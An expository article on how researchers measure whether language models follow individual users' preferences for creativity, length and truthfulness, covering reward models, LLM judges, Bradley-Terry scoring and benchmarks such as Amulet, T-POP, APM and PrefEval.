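# Measuring how well language models follow personal preferences for creativity, length and truthfulness with automatic judges

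## What it means to follow a user's preference

Preference following is the degree to which a response does what a particular user wants, rather than what the average user wants. The preference may concern any property of the response, such as its length, formality or inventiveness. Evaluators call such a property a trait, and published tests cover creative, verbose, concise and uplifting answers, among others. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) note in *APM* that models typically write for the average user, although people differ in the tone, length and formality they want and often don't state these preferences in their prompts.

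Suppose three users ask a model why Earth has seasons. The first wants a concise answer, such as "Earth's axis tilts about 23.4 degrees, so each hemisphere gets stronger sunlight for half the year." The second wants a creative answer, such as one that describes Earth circling the Sun like a dancer who never straightens up, with the north leaning into the light in June and the south in December. The third wants detail, perhaps 300 words on the angle of sunlight, the length of the day, the solstices, and the fact that Earth is closest to the Sun in early January. All three answers are correct, but no single response can be best for everyone because the first and third users want very different lengths. Creativity is easier to combine with the other preferences, since a short answer can include one good image, but a reader who only wants the fact would prefer the answer without it.

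In *PREF*, Fu, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) base their evaluation method on the assumption that readers with unlimited attention would be happy with one exhaustive answer and would not need personalisation. Real readers, they argue, have little patience and want what matters to them first, even if the answer then leaves other things out. This counts against putting a short answer first and the detail after it. The assumption explains disagreements over length well, but it explains those over creativity less well, because a reader with unlimited time can still find a plain answer dull.

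Averaging over users hides the problem. Here are some invented ratings from 1 to 5:

| Answer | User who wants it concise | User who wants it creative | User who wants detail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen words | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| The dancer | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 300 words | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2.7 |
| Plain, 100 words | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.3 |

The plain 100-word answer has the best average score but is nobody's favourite. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) makes the same point about whole models, using the example of a software developer who likes terse, precise replies and a novelist who likes elaborate ones. A ranking that averages their votes may recommend a model that is mediocre for both.

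### Quality, match and truth

A single rating can mix up general quality (the clear, useful answer that nearly every reader wants), match to the requested trait, and truth. An answer can fail on any one of these and succeed on the other two. The 300-word answer is well written and correct, but it is too long for the user who asked for brevity. "Summer comes when Earth swings closest to the Sun" is short and reads well, but it is false. A string of notes such as "tilt, sunlight angle, day length" is short and correct but hardly counts as an answer. If a rater gives each of them 3 out of 5, the scores don't show that their faults differ.

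*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a response can be good by general standards and still fail to match what the user wanted. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a rubric, a list of separate criteria specific to the user who asked it. A model wrote one answer that meets the rubric and another that deliberately avoids it, and five annotators scored both from 1 to 5. On questions about society and culture, the answers that met the rubric averaged 4.99 for factuality and 4.93 for the personal criteria, while those that avoided it averaged 4.72 and 1.49. Across the three subject areas, the avoiding answers also scored between 0.27 and 0.67 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness. Those gaps are small next to the 3.4 points on the personal criteria, but they all favor the answers that met the rubric, so a scorer that looked only at general quality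 could use them to help identify the preferred answer.

Length, creativity and truthfulness also need different measures. Length is easy to measure because programs can count words and agree on the result, but whether a response is the right length depends on what the user wants. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for an opinion on a one-sentence definition of the US electoral college. The recommended reply says the definition is accurate, short and fine for a quick explanation, then lists what a fuller one could add. The definition is equally accurate whether the reader wants a quick explanation or a fuller one.

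Creativity can't be measured by counting words, so a person or a model has to read the dancer sentence and judge whether the image is fresh or stale. Readers will disagree. To assess truthfulness, an evaluator has to check the claims against the world. Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, make this check manageable by taking their questions from existing multiple-choice tests, where every question has a right answer whatever the user's preference.

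### Truth as a trait or as a condition

Evaluators disagree, mostly without arguing about it, over where truth belongs. Ma and colleagues treat it as one trait among others: factuality gets its own 1-to-5 score, next to relevance, helpfulness and the personal criteria. Okite and colleagues make it a condition. In their scheme a response to a user with a relevant preference succeeds only if

$$\text{Accurate}(y) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ \text{Followed}(y, P) = 1,$$

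where $y$ is the response and $P$ the set of things the model knows about the user. If nothing in $P$ bears on the question, accuracy alone decides. Fu and colleagues impose a similar rule on their judge, under which a good match to the user never excuses a factual error.

The choice matters as soon as somebody combines the scores. Give the false sentence about summer 1 for factuality and 5 for relevance, helpfulness and match, and it averages 4. A correct but rather wordy answer with 5, 4, 4 and 3 also averages 4. With truth as a trait the two tie; with truth as a condition the false one fails outright. (Ma and colleagues report their four scores separately, so they avoid this trap.)

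The companies that build the models lean towards the condition. OpenAI's text of October 2025 states that, for objective questions, the factual content of a response should not vary with the user's phrasing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 2026 revision that, among other things, clarifies how a model should handle false premises. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models treats honesty as part of ethical conduct, which it generally ranks above helpfulness when the two conflict.

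Taken literally, though, the condition would ban much creative writing, including a metaphor that calls Earth a dancer. In OpenAI's example, a user wants made-up government statistics for a satirical article, and inventing them is not lying because the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. By the same reasoning, the dancer metaphor is harmless in a piece about the seasons, but a line about Earth "swinging close to its stove in July" is not, because a reader could wrongly conclude that Earth is closer to the Sun in July.

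Requiring every claim in an answer to be correct penalises users who ask for detail, because longer answers have more chances to contain an error. If each claim independently has a 99% chance of being right, an answer with five claims is free of error 95% of the time, but one with forty claims only 67% of the time. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because only the final answer counts. For long free-form answers, a graded factuality score is more informative, as long as it isn't averaged into the style score. For short factual questions, the all-or-nothing requirement seems right, because asking for brevity doesn't mean accepting a wrong answer, and Okite and colleagues found that even GPT-4.1 lost about 5% of its correct answers when they added a preference.

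### Stated and unstated preferences

A user states an explicit preference directly ("keep it short"). The model has to infer an implicit preference from earlier conversations, for example when a user keeps cutting its drafts in half. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of both kinds. It uses 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, chosen so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference. In one pair, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. Each preference appears in one explicit form and two implicit ones. In the explicit form, the user states the preference in one sentence. In the first implicit form, the model offers several options and the user accepts or rejects some of them. In the second, the user reveals the preference in a single sentence of a four-to-eight-turn conversation about something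 else.

Disliking jazz is a preference about content, while wanting short answers is a preference about manner. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) calls these topical and behavioural preferences, and either kind can be explicit or implicit. Preferences for creativity and length are behavioural, which makes it harder to establish that a response has violated them. Suggesting a jazz club to someone who dislikes jazz is plainly a violation, but people could disagree about whether a 120-word answer is short enough for someone who wants concise ones.

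Models find implicit preferences harder to follow than explicit ones. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) compares four ways of expressing a preference: a direct statement, a mention buried in context, a hint carried by the user's style, and feedback on past experience. Scores were lower for the implicit forms than for the explicit ones on every rating dimension. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), variants of GPT-5 reached only 40 to 55% accuracy on implicit preferences. Evaluators need to know which kind of preference a test contains to interpret its results. A low score on an explicit request means the model did not follow it, but a low score on an implicit preference may mean the model could have written a concise answer and failed to notice that the user wanted one.

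### Scores, comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A judge is a language model that an evaluator prompts to score or compare other models' responses. A reward model gives each response a numerical score, and developers train it to do so on preference data, which are records of which of two responses people liked better. Developers mainly use reward models to train other models, but sometimes also to evaluate them.

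Either can rate one response alone (pointwise), such as 4 out of 5 for concision, or pick the better of two (pairwise). Ma and colleagues test reward models in both modes. Some models score each answer separately and are counted as correct if the answer that fits the user gets a strictly higher score. Others read both answers together and pick a winner. For these, the evaluators shuffle the order of the answers, because position can affect the choice. Pairwise comparison avoids the need to define what a 4 means, but it doesn't show how good the responses are, since one of two dreadful answers still wins.

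The win rate is the share of pairwise comparisons that a system wins against a stated opponent. A win rate of 60% is uninformative unless the reader knows the opponent. For preference following, the natural opponent is the non-personalised baseline, which is the same model answering the same question with no information about the user.

To get from many comparisons to one number per response or per system, evaluators mostly use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each competitor a positive strength $\beta$ and takes the probability that A beats B to be

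$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\beta_A}{\beta_A + \beta_B} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}, \qquad r = \ln \beta.$$

With strengths of 3 and 1, A wins with probability 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Reward models use the right-hand form, which has rewards $r$ in place of strengths, and training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. In the example the rewards are 1.10 and 0. Rewards of 101.10 and 100 would give the same 0.75, since the probability depends only on the difference between them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single reward score has no meaning as a probability. A reward of 4.2, for example, does not by itself show that a response is good.

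The formula also shows what happens when users disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A single reward model for both has to fit a probability of one half, so the reward gap shrinks to about zero and neither user gets what they want. If 70% of users preferred the formal response, the gap would be ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and the model would favour formality even for the other 30%. The paper's remedy, which builds on earlier work, is to share several reward functions across users, each for a different style, and weight them differently for each user.

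A shared model can score well above chance without any information about the user. The best one that Ma and colleagues tested picked the answer that fitted the user in up to 75.9% of pairs, where guessing gives 50%. They attribute this to an overlap between personal criteria and what people like in general, so accuracy above chance is weak evidence of personalisation.

The other option is to fit the Bradley-Terry model separately for each user, which takes many votes. Gârbacea and colleagues did this for 115 people who had each voted at least 25 times on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the responses of two models. They then correlated each person's ranking with the overall one, and the average correlation was 0.04. When they used Elo ratings, a system from chess that adjusts ratings slightly after each game, the same votes gave 0.43. They take the difference to mean that Bradley-Terry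 is more sensitive to individual taste, but noise could explain it at least as well. With 20 models there are 190 possible pairings, and a person with 25 votes has covered at most 25 of them. In an unadjusted fit, a model that won its only vote also gets an unlimited strength. Users surely differ, but the 0.04 correlation probably exaggerates how much.

### Why a model does the judging

Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, score a text by counting the word sequences it shares with a reference answer. For the seasons question, that would require a separate reference for each user. None exists because, as Spohn and colleagues point out, users read an assistant's responses and do not write reference answers of their own. With one common reference, the score depends only on the response and the reference, so the sixteen-word answer would get the same score whether the user had asked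 for brevity or for detail.

Human raters can take the user into account, and Fu and colleagues still call human judgments the gold standard. But human raters are slow, expensive and inconsistent with one another. In the study by Ma and colleagues, annotators scored 5,660 responses on four dimensions, for a total of 22,640 scores. Those scores cover one fixed set of answers, so a new model's answers would have to be scored separately.

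A judge needs no reference answer and can evaluate every new model. But Fu and colleagues object that well-known benchmarks with a model as judge, such as MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, apply one idea of a good answer to everybody. To measure preference following, evaluators therefore include the user's preference in the judge's prompt. For example, Zhao and colleagues have Claude 3 Sonnet answer four yes-or-no questions about each response: whether it violates the preference, whether it acknowledges the preference, whether it makes one up, and whether it helps. Such narrow questions make the judge less likely to reward good writing instead of the requested style, a fault Spohn and colleagues found with broader questions.

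## A published test of creative, verbose, concise and uplifting answers

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) built a test of creative, verbose, concise and uplifting answers for *Amulet*, a paper on steering a model towards a user's wishes while it writes. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *CoSteer* (2026) reused its questions and traits. Each paper proposes a steering method of the same name and uses the test to compare it with older methods. Because three groups ran nearly the same test, their tables also show how much the scores depend on details of the set-up.

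### Where the questions come from

One set of questions is older than the test. Gao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Alignment*, wanted to measure how well models adapt to different people. They started from 60 real questions about technology, daily life, careers, health and diet, and drew up four contrasting descriptions of a user for each. With GPT-4 they expanded these to 1,000 questions, each with four users and a response to suit each user. After they removed questions and users that were too alike, 548 questions remained. (The paper gives the total as 536, but its percentages fit 548, which is the number in *Amulet* and *T-POP*.)

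In the original test, the model had to choose which of the four responses suited a randomly selected user, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4 scored 91.1%, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 66.1%. A program can mark this test without a judge, but the test only measures whether a model can recognise a suitable answer, not whether it can write one.

Zhang and colleagues kept the 548 older questions but dropped the users and their responses. They added 1,236 questions from HelpSteer, a collection for testing how well models follow instructions, 3,845 from UltraChat, which covers general conversation, and 811 from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, for a total of 6,440. The older questions, such as "What is the best mobile phone brand currently?", are still called Personal, although without the users they are no more personal than the rest.

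### From question to score

The evaluator adds a sentence to each question asking for one trait, such as "Your answer should be creative as much as possible", and repeats the question for all four traits by changing the adjective. These preferences are explicit, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can infer what a user wants.

Each method then answers every question. These are the methods in the three papers:

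- The baseline is the model answering the bare question, without the added sentence.
- Prompting means that the model reads the added sentence and answers as usual.
- Beam search keeps 16 partial answers in play and extends the most probable ones.
- Linear Alignment compares the probability of each possible next word with and without the added sentence, and pushes it further in the direction of the difference.
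- Amulet repeats a similar adjustment many times for each word, with a penalty for straying too far from the original probabilities.
- T-POP writes two answers, asks the user which fits better, and uses the choice to train a small reward model that guides later answers.
- CoSteer has a small model on the user's own device read the preference and steer a larger model in the cloud, which never sees it.

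Suppose the word "dancer" has a 2% chance of coming next without the added sentence and a 6% chance with it, a ratio of 3. At double strength, Linear Alignment multiplies the 2% by 3 squared to get 18%, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%.

The main scorer is ArmoRM, an eight-billion-parameter reward model that rates several qualities separately. Zhang and colleagues used its score for instruction following because they found it hard to get data to train a reward model on such open-ended traits. ArmoRM therefore has to treat "be creative" as one more instruction, and it needs the trait as input along with the answer. The scores suggest that it received both. *CoSteer* switched off random sampling, so a model that doesn't know the preference writes the same answer whatever the user wants. On the Personal questions, those identical answers from Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.81 for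 uplifting and 0.70 for concise.

Across all four question sets, however, the same answers averaged 0.69 for verbose and 0.70 for concise, although those requests are opposites. Answers of medium length might deserve middling marks on both, or ArmoRM's score might mostly reflect an answer's general quality.

As a further check, GPT-4o reads two answers and picks the one that fits the trait better. Zhang and colleagues say only that this makes the evaluation more complete. Qu and colleagues use the average ArmoRM score to measure how strongly a method personalises its answers, and the win rate against the baseline, as judged by GPT-4o, to measure how consistently it does so. They also expect GPT-4o to catch nuances that a single reward model could miss.

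### Amulet's results

Zhang and colleagues compared the average ArmoRM scores of the baseline, prompting, beam search, Linear Alignment and Amulet in 64 settings, which combined four models, four question sets and four traits. Amulet had the highest score in 75% of the settings and Linear Alignment in 20%, while the baseline never came first. Amulet came first most often for creative answers (15 of 16 settings, or 93.8%), followed by uplifting (81.2%), concise (75%) and verbose (50%) answers.

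In GPT-4o's ranking, verbose and concise switched places, which made concise Amulet's weakest trait. Amulet still won 61.7% of its comparisons with Linear Alignment on concise answers.

A count of first places treats narrow and wide wins the same. With Llama-3.1-8B on the Personal questions, Amulet scored 0.62 for creativity, against 0.46 for Linear Alignment and 0.35 for the baseline. With Mistral-7B on HelpSteer, it scored 0.41 for uplifting, against 0.40 for Linear Alignment. The choice of traits also helped Amulet. Zhang and colleagues tested eight traits and reported four that they call representative in the main text. On the other four (sycophantic, formal, pleasant and complex), Amulet came first in 57.8% of settings, so its share over all eight is about 66%.

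### Different numbers from the same reward model

*CoSteer* used 200 questions from each set and scored these four traits with ArmoRM alone. Its baseline scores are far higher than those in *Amulet*, and the effect of prompting is much larger. These are the creativity scores for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the four question sets:

| Paper | Baseline | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| *Amulet* | 0.33 | 0.34 |
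| *CoSteer* | 0.70 | 0.89 |

In *Amulet*, asking for creativity barely raises the reward scores, which leaves plenty of room for a better method. *CoSteer* finds asking so effective that it treats prompting the large model as close to the best possible result. GPT-4o's verdicts fit *CoSteer* better. In tests by Qu and colleagues, GPT-4o judged the prompted Llama-3.1-8B answer more creative than the baseline's in 95.9% of comparisons. *Amulet*'s reward scores therefore probably understate the effect of a simple request.

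It isn't clear why the numbers differ so much. *CoSteer* names ArmoRM as its scorer but doesn't specify which of ArmoRM's scores it used. Length limits could also matter, since a scorer might well give an unfinished answer a lower score. Some sample answers in *Amulet* stop mid-sentence because they reached a token limit, and Qu and colleagues cap answers at 128 tokens, roughly 100 words. Whatever the cause, ArmoRM scores are only comparable within one paper's set-up.

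A tight length limit is especially a problem for the verbose trait, because no answer can be long. Amulet's sample verbose answer on avoiding travel scams fills the available space with wording such as "peripatetic individuals" and the non-word "unwavelmable", and breaks off before giving any tips. The answer is wordy, but a user who wanted detail would learn nothing from it.

### Where the two scorers disagree

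The clearest conflict between ArmoRM and GPT-4o comes from Qu and colleagues, for verbose answers by Qwen2-7B to the Personal questions:

| Method | Average ArmoRM score | Win rate against the baseline (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.31 | n/a |
| Prompting | 0.31 | 93.3% |
| Beam search | 0.31 | 96.7% |
| Linear Alignment | 0.30 | 100% |
| Amulet | 0.28 | 73.7% |
| T-POP | 0.43 | 90.3% |

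T-POP has by far the highest reward score, but three of the other four methods have a higher win rate. Linear Alignment's reward score is slightly below the baseline's, yet GPT-4o preferred its answers every time.

The difference between strength and consistency can explain T-POP's numbers. If the baseline scores 0.31 on each of ten questions, and another method scores 0.45 on nine and 0.25 on the tenth, the second method has an average of 0.43 and a win rate of 90%, almost exactly T-POP's result. A method that makes a smaller improvement on every question would have a lower average and a higher win rate.

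But the distinction can't explain Linear Alignment's results. If its answer had scored higher than the baseline's on all 548 questions by ArmoRM's standard, its average would also be higher, but it is lower. So either the two scorers use different standards or they scored different answers.

The two columns of the table may describe different answers. In the tables of Qu and colleagues, 239 of the 240 reward scores for the baseline and the four older methods match those in *Amulet* to two decimal places, so they probably took the scores from that earlier paper. But GPT-4o needed the text of the answers to compare them, and Qu and colleagues may have generated new ones for this. Running ArmoRM on the answers that GPT-4o compared would settle the question.

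The two scorers also disagree elsewhere in the paper, which gives both a reward score and a win rate for 36 settings (three models, three question sets and four traits). In 25 of them, the method with the highest reward score also has the highest win rate or ties for it. The scorers agree on the winner in all nine settings for creativity, but disagree in three of nine for verbose, three for uplifting and five for concise. The result for concise is odd because length is the easiest of these properties to measure. A very short answer may satisfy a request for concision but leave something out, and the scorers may weigh the omission differently. GPT-4o was instructed in this test to consider only the trait and ignore general quality, while ArmoRM had no such instruction.

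### Truth goes unscored

Neither Qu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report whether any answers to the test's 811 TruthfulQA questions are true, although Qu and colleagues describe these questions as a way to assess factuality. They used only the questions and scored the answers for the trait, as with the other sets.

An example in *Amulet* shows what this misses. A user wants a concise answer to which language has the most speakers in the world without being an official language of the United States. The baseline rules out Mandarin, suggests Spanish and ends with Arabic. With prompting, the model first names Mandarin and then calls Hindi more accurate. Linear Alignment gives Arabic and Amulet gives Mandarin, each in one sentence. The four answers can't all be right, but Zhang and colleagues use the example only to show that Amulet is concise and don't say which language is correct.

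These methods could plausibly make errors more common, because they raise the probability of words that fit the trait without checking whether the resulting sentence is true. A method could therefore rank higher in these tables while getting more questions wrong. The same results are consistent with a method being just as accurate as the baseline.

### Win rates near the ceiling

Qu and colleagues report an average win rate of 94.2% for T-POP over the 36 settings, against a model that was not given the user's request. They take this as a sign of very reliable personalisation, but almost any method that responds to the request will beat that model, including plain prompting. For concise answers by Llama-3.1-8B to the Personal questions, the win rates of all five methods range from 96.2% to 97.4%. With 548 questions, sampling error alone is about 1.4 points in either direction, so these differences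 are too small to rank the methods. The ArmoRM scores for the same methods differ widely, from 0.44 for prompting to 0.67 for Amulet.

Comparing two methods directly is more informative than comparing each with a baseline. In this setting, Amulet beat the baseline 97.3% of the time and Linear Alignment beat it 97.2%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, Amulet should win 50.9% of its direct comparisons with Linear Alignment. When Zhang and colleagues ran that comparison with the same model, trait and questions, Amulet won more than 54%, even though they allowed ties.

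Gao and colleagues had already noticed a similar problem in 2024, when they used GPT-4 to judge general quality. They compared Linear Alignment with a method that generated 50 answers and used a reward model to pick the best. That method won 48.6% of comparisons against the original model and Linear Alignment won 40.9%, but the two were about level when GPT-4 compared them directly. Gao and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 can more easily choose between two answers from the same model, because these tend to differ in only one respect.

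The ceiling also depends on the judge. Qu and colleagues repeated the comparison for concise answers with two other models in GPT-4o's place:

| Judge | Prompting | Beam search | Linear Alignment | Amulet | T-POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 96.2% | 97.2% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.4% | 75.9% | 96.9% | 97.6% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.4% | 72.4% | 83.2% | 91.2% | 90.9% |

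Prompting scores level with the best methods when GPT-4o is the judge, but 25 points behind T-POP when DeepSeek-V3.2 is. (The paper's main table has GPT-4o's figures for prompting and beam search the other way round.) All three judges compared the same methods with the same baseline, so anyone using GPT-4o alone would have concluded that the choice of method hardly matters.

### One model as both user and judge

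T-POP needs a user who says which of two answers is better, and Qu and colleagues used GPT-4o as that user. In each of 100 rounds, GPT-4o picked the answer that fitted the trait better, and T-POP adjusted its small reward model to match. Afterwards GPT-4o, with the same prompt, judged T-POP's final answers against the baseline's. If GPT-4o tended to rate answers with exclamation marks as more uplifting, T-POP would learn to use them and score higher in the final comparison, whether or not a human reader found the answers uplifting. The other methods had no chance to learn GPT-4o's preferences.

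Qu and colleagues recognise the risk and offer two replies. The first is that ArmoRM, which was not used in training, also gives T-POP higher reward scores than Amulet, by 14.7% on average. Nearly all of that lead comes from Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, and the two methods score about the same on Llama-3.1-8B.

Their other reply is the comparison of judges in the table above. If T-POP had only learned to match GPT-4o's preferences, its win rate should fall more than Amulet's when another model is the judge. With Qwen3-235B, T-POP's win rate falls by 6.5 points and Amulet's by 6.1, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 both rise slightly. This is good evidence, but it covers only one model, one trait and one question set, on which T-POP and Amulet started level. For verbose answers by Qwen2-7B, GPT-4o gave T-POP an average win rate of 93.4% and Amulet 78.6%. Shared preferences could matter most where the lead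 is that large, and the paper doesn't report results from the other judges for this case.

Another experiment in the paper raises doubts about the reward scores themselves. To imitate unreliable users, Qu and colleagues reversed some of GPT-4o's choices during training, again for concise answers by Llama-3.1-8B:

| Choices reversed | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 |
| 37 | 0.649 |
| 49 | 0.610 |
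| 89 | 0.493 |
| Untrained reward model | 0.451 |

The T-POP paper concludes that the method handles moderate noise well, and the small drop in score after 37 reversals supports that. But with 49 of about 100 choices reversed, the feedback carries almost no information about whether the user wants concise answers, and the score is still far above that of the untrained reward model. With 89 reversed, the simulated user is mostly asking for the opposite of concision, yet the score is still slightly above the untrained model's. If these figures hold up in repeated runs, a good part of T-POP's gain in this setting comes from something other than learning what the user wants.

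## Choosing the traits, the questions and the users

Zhang and colleagues picked their four main traits by hand, and the choice helped their method. Anyone who builds a new test also has to choose traits, along with questions where those traits make a difference and users whose wishes the model can learn in a realistic way. Most published tests assume that a model should always do what the user prefers, which is a poor assumption for style.

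### Traits with one good end and traits with two

In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people in the United States rate 37,120 responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 4. The raters scored each response without comparing it to others.

On the correctness scale, a 4 means everything is accurate and no necessary detail is missing, and a 0 means everything is wrong, so the scale mixes truth with completeness. In one example from the raters' guide, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the response copies the passage's opening sentence. The sentence is true, but the response gets only 1 for correctness, presumably because it leaves out nearly everything else. An evaluator who uses this scale could mark down a true but selective answer that suits a user who likes brevity.

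Neither end of the verbosity scale is better than the other. A 0 means the response is as short as it can be, a 2 means average length, and a 4 means long, detailed or wordy. Raters judge length against what the prompt calls for, so two responses of the same length can get different scores. If the prompt is a yes-or-no question, a bare "yes" is succinct, while a response that restates the question and explains the answer is verbose.

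Even so, Wang and colleagues treated higher ratings as better when they used them. They trained a model to write responses at any requested level of each attribute, and by default they requested a 4 for all five, including verbosity. They set creativity and humour, which came from another dataset, to 0. Users could change these settings, and turning verbosity up raised the average response length from 422 to 1,125 characters.

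Verbosity correlated only weakly with helpfulness (0.26, against 0.85 for correctness), and in the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), the correlation fell to 0.06. Individual raters could still care about length, because if half liked long answers and half liked short ones, their preferences would cancel out.

When either end of a scale is something a user could reasonably want, the same scale can represent users with opposite preferences. *ORBIT* (2026), which presents a method for steering several traits at once, reverses HelpSteer's verbosity scale to define "concise". Correctness is different, because reversing its scale would define a preference for wrong answers.

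In *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 rated 255,864 responses from a pool of 17 models for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025). The scale for instruction following runs from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (full compliance). A higher score is better on all four criteria, so the ratings can show that one response is better than another, but not which user it would suit. Wang and colleagues also distrusted GPT-4's ratings of this kind because nobody had checked them against human judgments afterwards.

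Such criteria can have the same name but different definitions. In *UltraFeedback*, models get an instruction based on one of the principles before they answer, and the truthfulness instruction is to stick to the facts and make nothing up. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reuses these instructions but prints that one under honesty. Its truthfulness instruction is about admitting uncertainty, with words such as "probably" and "I guess". A confident, correct response does better by the first definition of truthfulness than by the second, so an evaluator who borrows a trait needs to read its definition.

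### Cutting a list of traits down

Many of the style adjectives that a language model proposes will overlap or hardly vary from one text to the next. Spohn and colleagues used statistics to deal with this when they built their benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping (APM). Language models proposed candidate traits, and the researchers removed near-duplicates and anything unrelated to style. The analysis started with the remaining 97 user attributes, which describe how a person writes prompts, and 112 response principles, which describe how a model answers. A judge then scored 10,000 prompts on every user attribute and 10,000 responses on every response principle.

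The first cut removes traits on which nearly all texts get the same score. It uses entropy, which measures how spread out the scores are:

$$H = -\sum_{s} p_s \log_2 p_s,$$

where $p_s$ is the share of texts with score $s$. If 95% of texts score 1 and the rest score 2, the entropy is 0.29 bits. If the scores spread evenly from 1 to 10, it is 3.32 bits. Spohn and colleagues dropped every trait below 1.5 bits, which left 67 user attributes and 88 response principles.

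If half the texts score 1 on a trait and the other half score 10, the scores have an entropy of exactly 1 bit. This filter would discard that trait, even though no trait could separate the texts better.

The next cut removes traits that overlap. Principal component analysis combines traits with correlated scores into components. If the list held only "verbose" and "terse", with a correlation of -0.8, one component would account for 90% of the variation in the standardised scores, so either trait alone would give almost as much information as both.

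Spohn and colleagues used parallel analysis to decide how many components to keep. They ran the same calculation on 100 sets of random numbers and ruled out components that explained no more variation than chance would produce. This left at most 10 components for user attributes, which explained 63% of the variation, and at most 12 for response principles, which explained 62%. They kept 10 for each list.

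Finally, a procedure called varimax rotation redraws the components so that each depends strongly on a few traits and hardly at all on the others. The correlation between a trait and a component is the trait's loading, and the trait with the largest loading (positive or negative) stands for the whole component. These are the five largest loadings on the two components that concern length:

| In users' prompts | Loading | In responses | Loading |
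|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | +0.88 | Elaborate | +0.84 |
| Simple language | -0.85 | Verbose | +0.79 |
| Wall of text | +0.84 | Depth-oriented | +0.78 |
| Sophisticated vocabulary | +0.79 | Granular | +0.60 |
| Terse | -0.79 | Terse | -0.59 |

Users who write long prompts also tend to use difficult words, so "verbose" and "simple language" are nearly opposite descriptions of the same prompts. A test that listed both as user attributes would count one difference twice. In responses, however, simple language isn't among the five strongest traits on the length component. It loads at -0.41 on another component, alongside "assumes no prior knowledge". A test can therefore treat a wish for long answers and a wish for plain words as separate preferences, much as HelpSteer rates verbosity and complexity separately. But all these figures depend on one judge, and if it can't tell wordy text from text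 that uses difficult words, the two will look like one trait.

The ten response principles that remain include "elaborate", "casual", "gentle" and "persuasive", but not "creative". The procedure would tend to exclude creativity because answers to ordinary questions are seldom inventive, so most would get similar low scores. Before computing the entropy, an evaluator who cares about a rare trait could add responses from models prompted to show it.

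"Acknowledges uncertainty" is also on the list, so some of APM's simulated users want less of it. *UltraFeedback* treats admitting uncertainty as something every response should do. Both approaches can be reasonable, since some hedging is only a habit of phrasing, but a model that drops a necessary "probably" to please a user makes its answer less accurate. Of the ten traits, I would least like to see this one scored purely as style.

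A method can also look much better just because its test uses a shorter list of traits. The best method in APM predicts a user's main preference from their earlier prompts and tells the model to follow it. With two traits in each list, this method beat the non-personalised baseline 4.6 times for every loss, but with ten traits it did so only 1.8 times. A longer list makes the right trait harder to predict, and more of its traits lead to similar responses.

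### Preferences from earlier in the conversation

The easiest test puts the preference in the prompt next to the question, but people expect an assistant to remember what they said earlier. Zhao and colleagues built the PrefEval benchmark to test whether models do this. They curated pairs of preferences and questions by hand, with help from GPT-4 and two Claude models, across 20 topics such as travel, shopping and pets. In one pair, a user who finds historic hotels old-fashioned asks for the best hotels in Rome.

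The user reveals the preference at the start of a conversation. Up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated exchanges from real chats follow, and then the user asks the question. In the main task, the model writes an answer. In a quicker version, which needs no judge, it picks the one option out of four that fits the preference. Across models, methods and conversation lengths, scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.73.

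For written answers, the judge's four yes-or-no verdicts combine into four types of error:

| Error | Violates the preference? | Acknowledges it? | Makes one up? | Helpful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the preference | Yes | No | n/a | Yes |
| Made-up preference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inconsistent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unhelpful | No | Either | n/a | No |

A response with none of these errors counts as following the preference. Splitting the verdict by error distinguishes a model that forgot the user's dislike of historic hotels from one that mentioned it but still recommended a palace. The rules are sometimes lenient. A response passes if it suits the user by luck, or if it invents a preference without violating the real one. The rules also have no category for a response that both violates the preference and is unhelpful. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of the judge's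 verdicts by hand and found 5% of them wrong.

Without any help, models did badly. After ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens, six models followed directly stated preferences in 10 to 17% of cases on average. (The paper's abstract puts most models below 10%, which is lower than its own averages.) Four stronger models took a smaller test on restaurant questions, both with and without a sentence reminding them to respect the user's preference:

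| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
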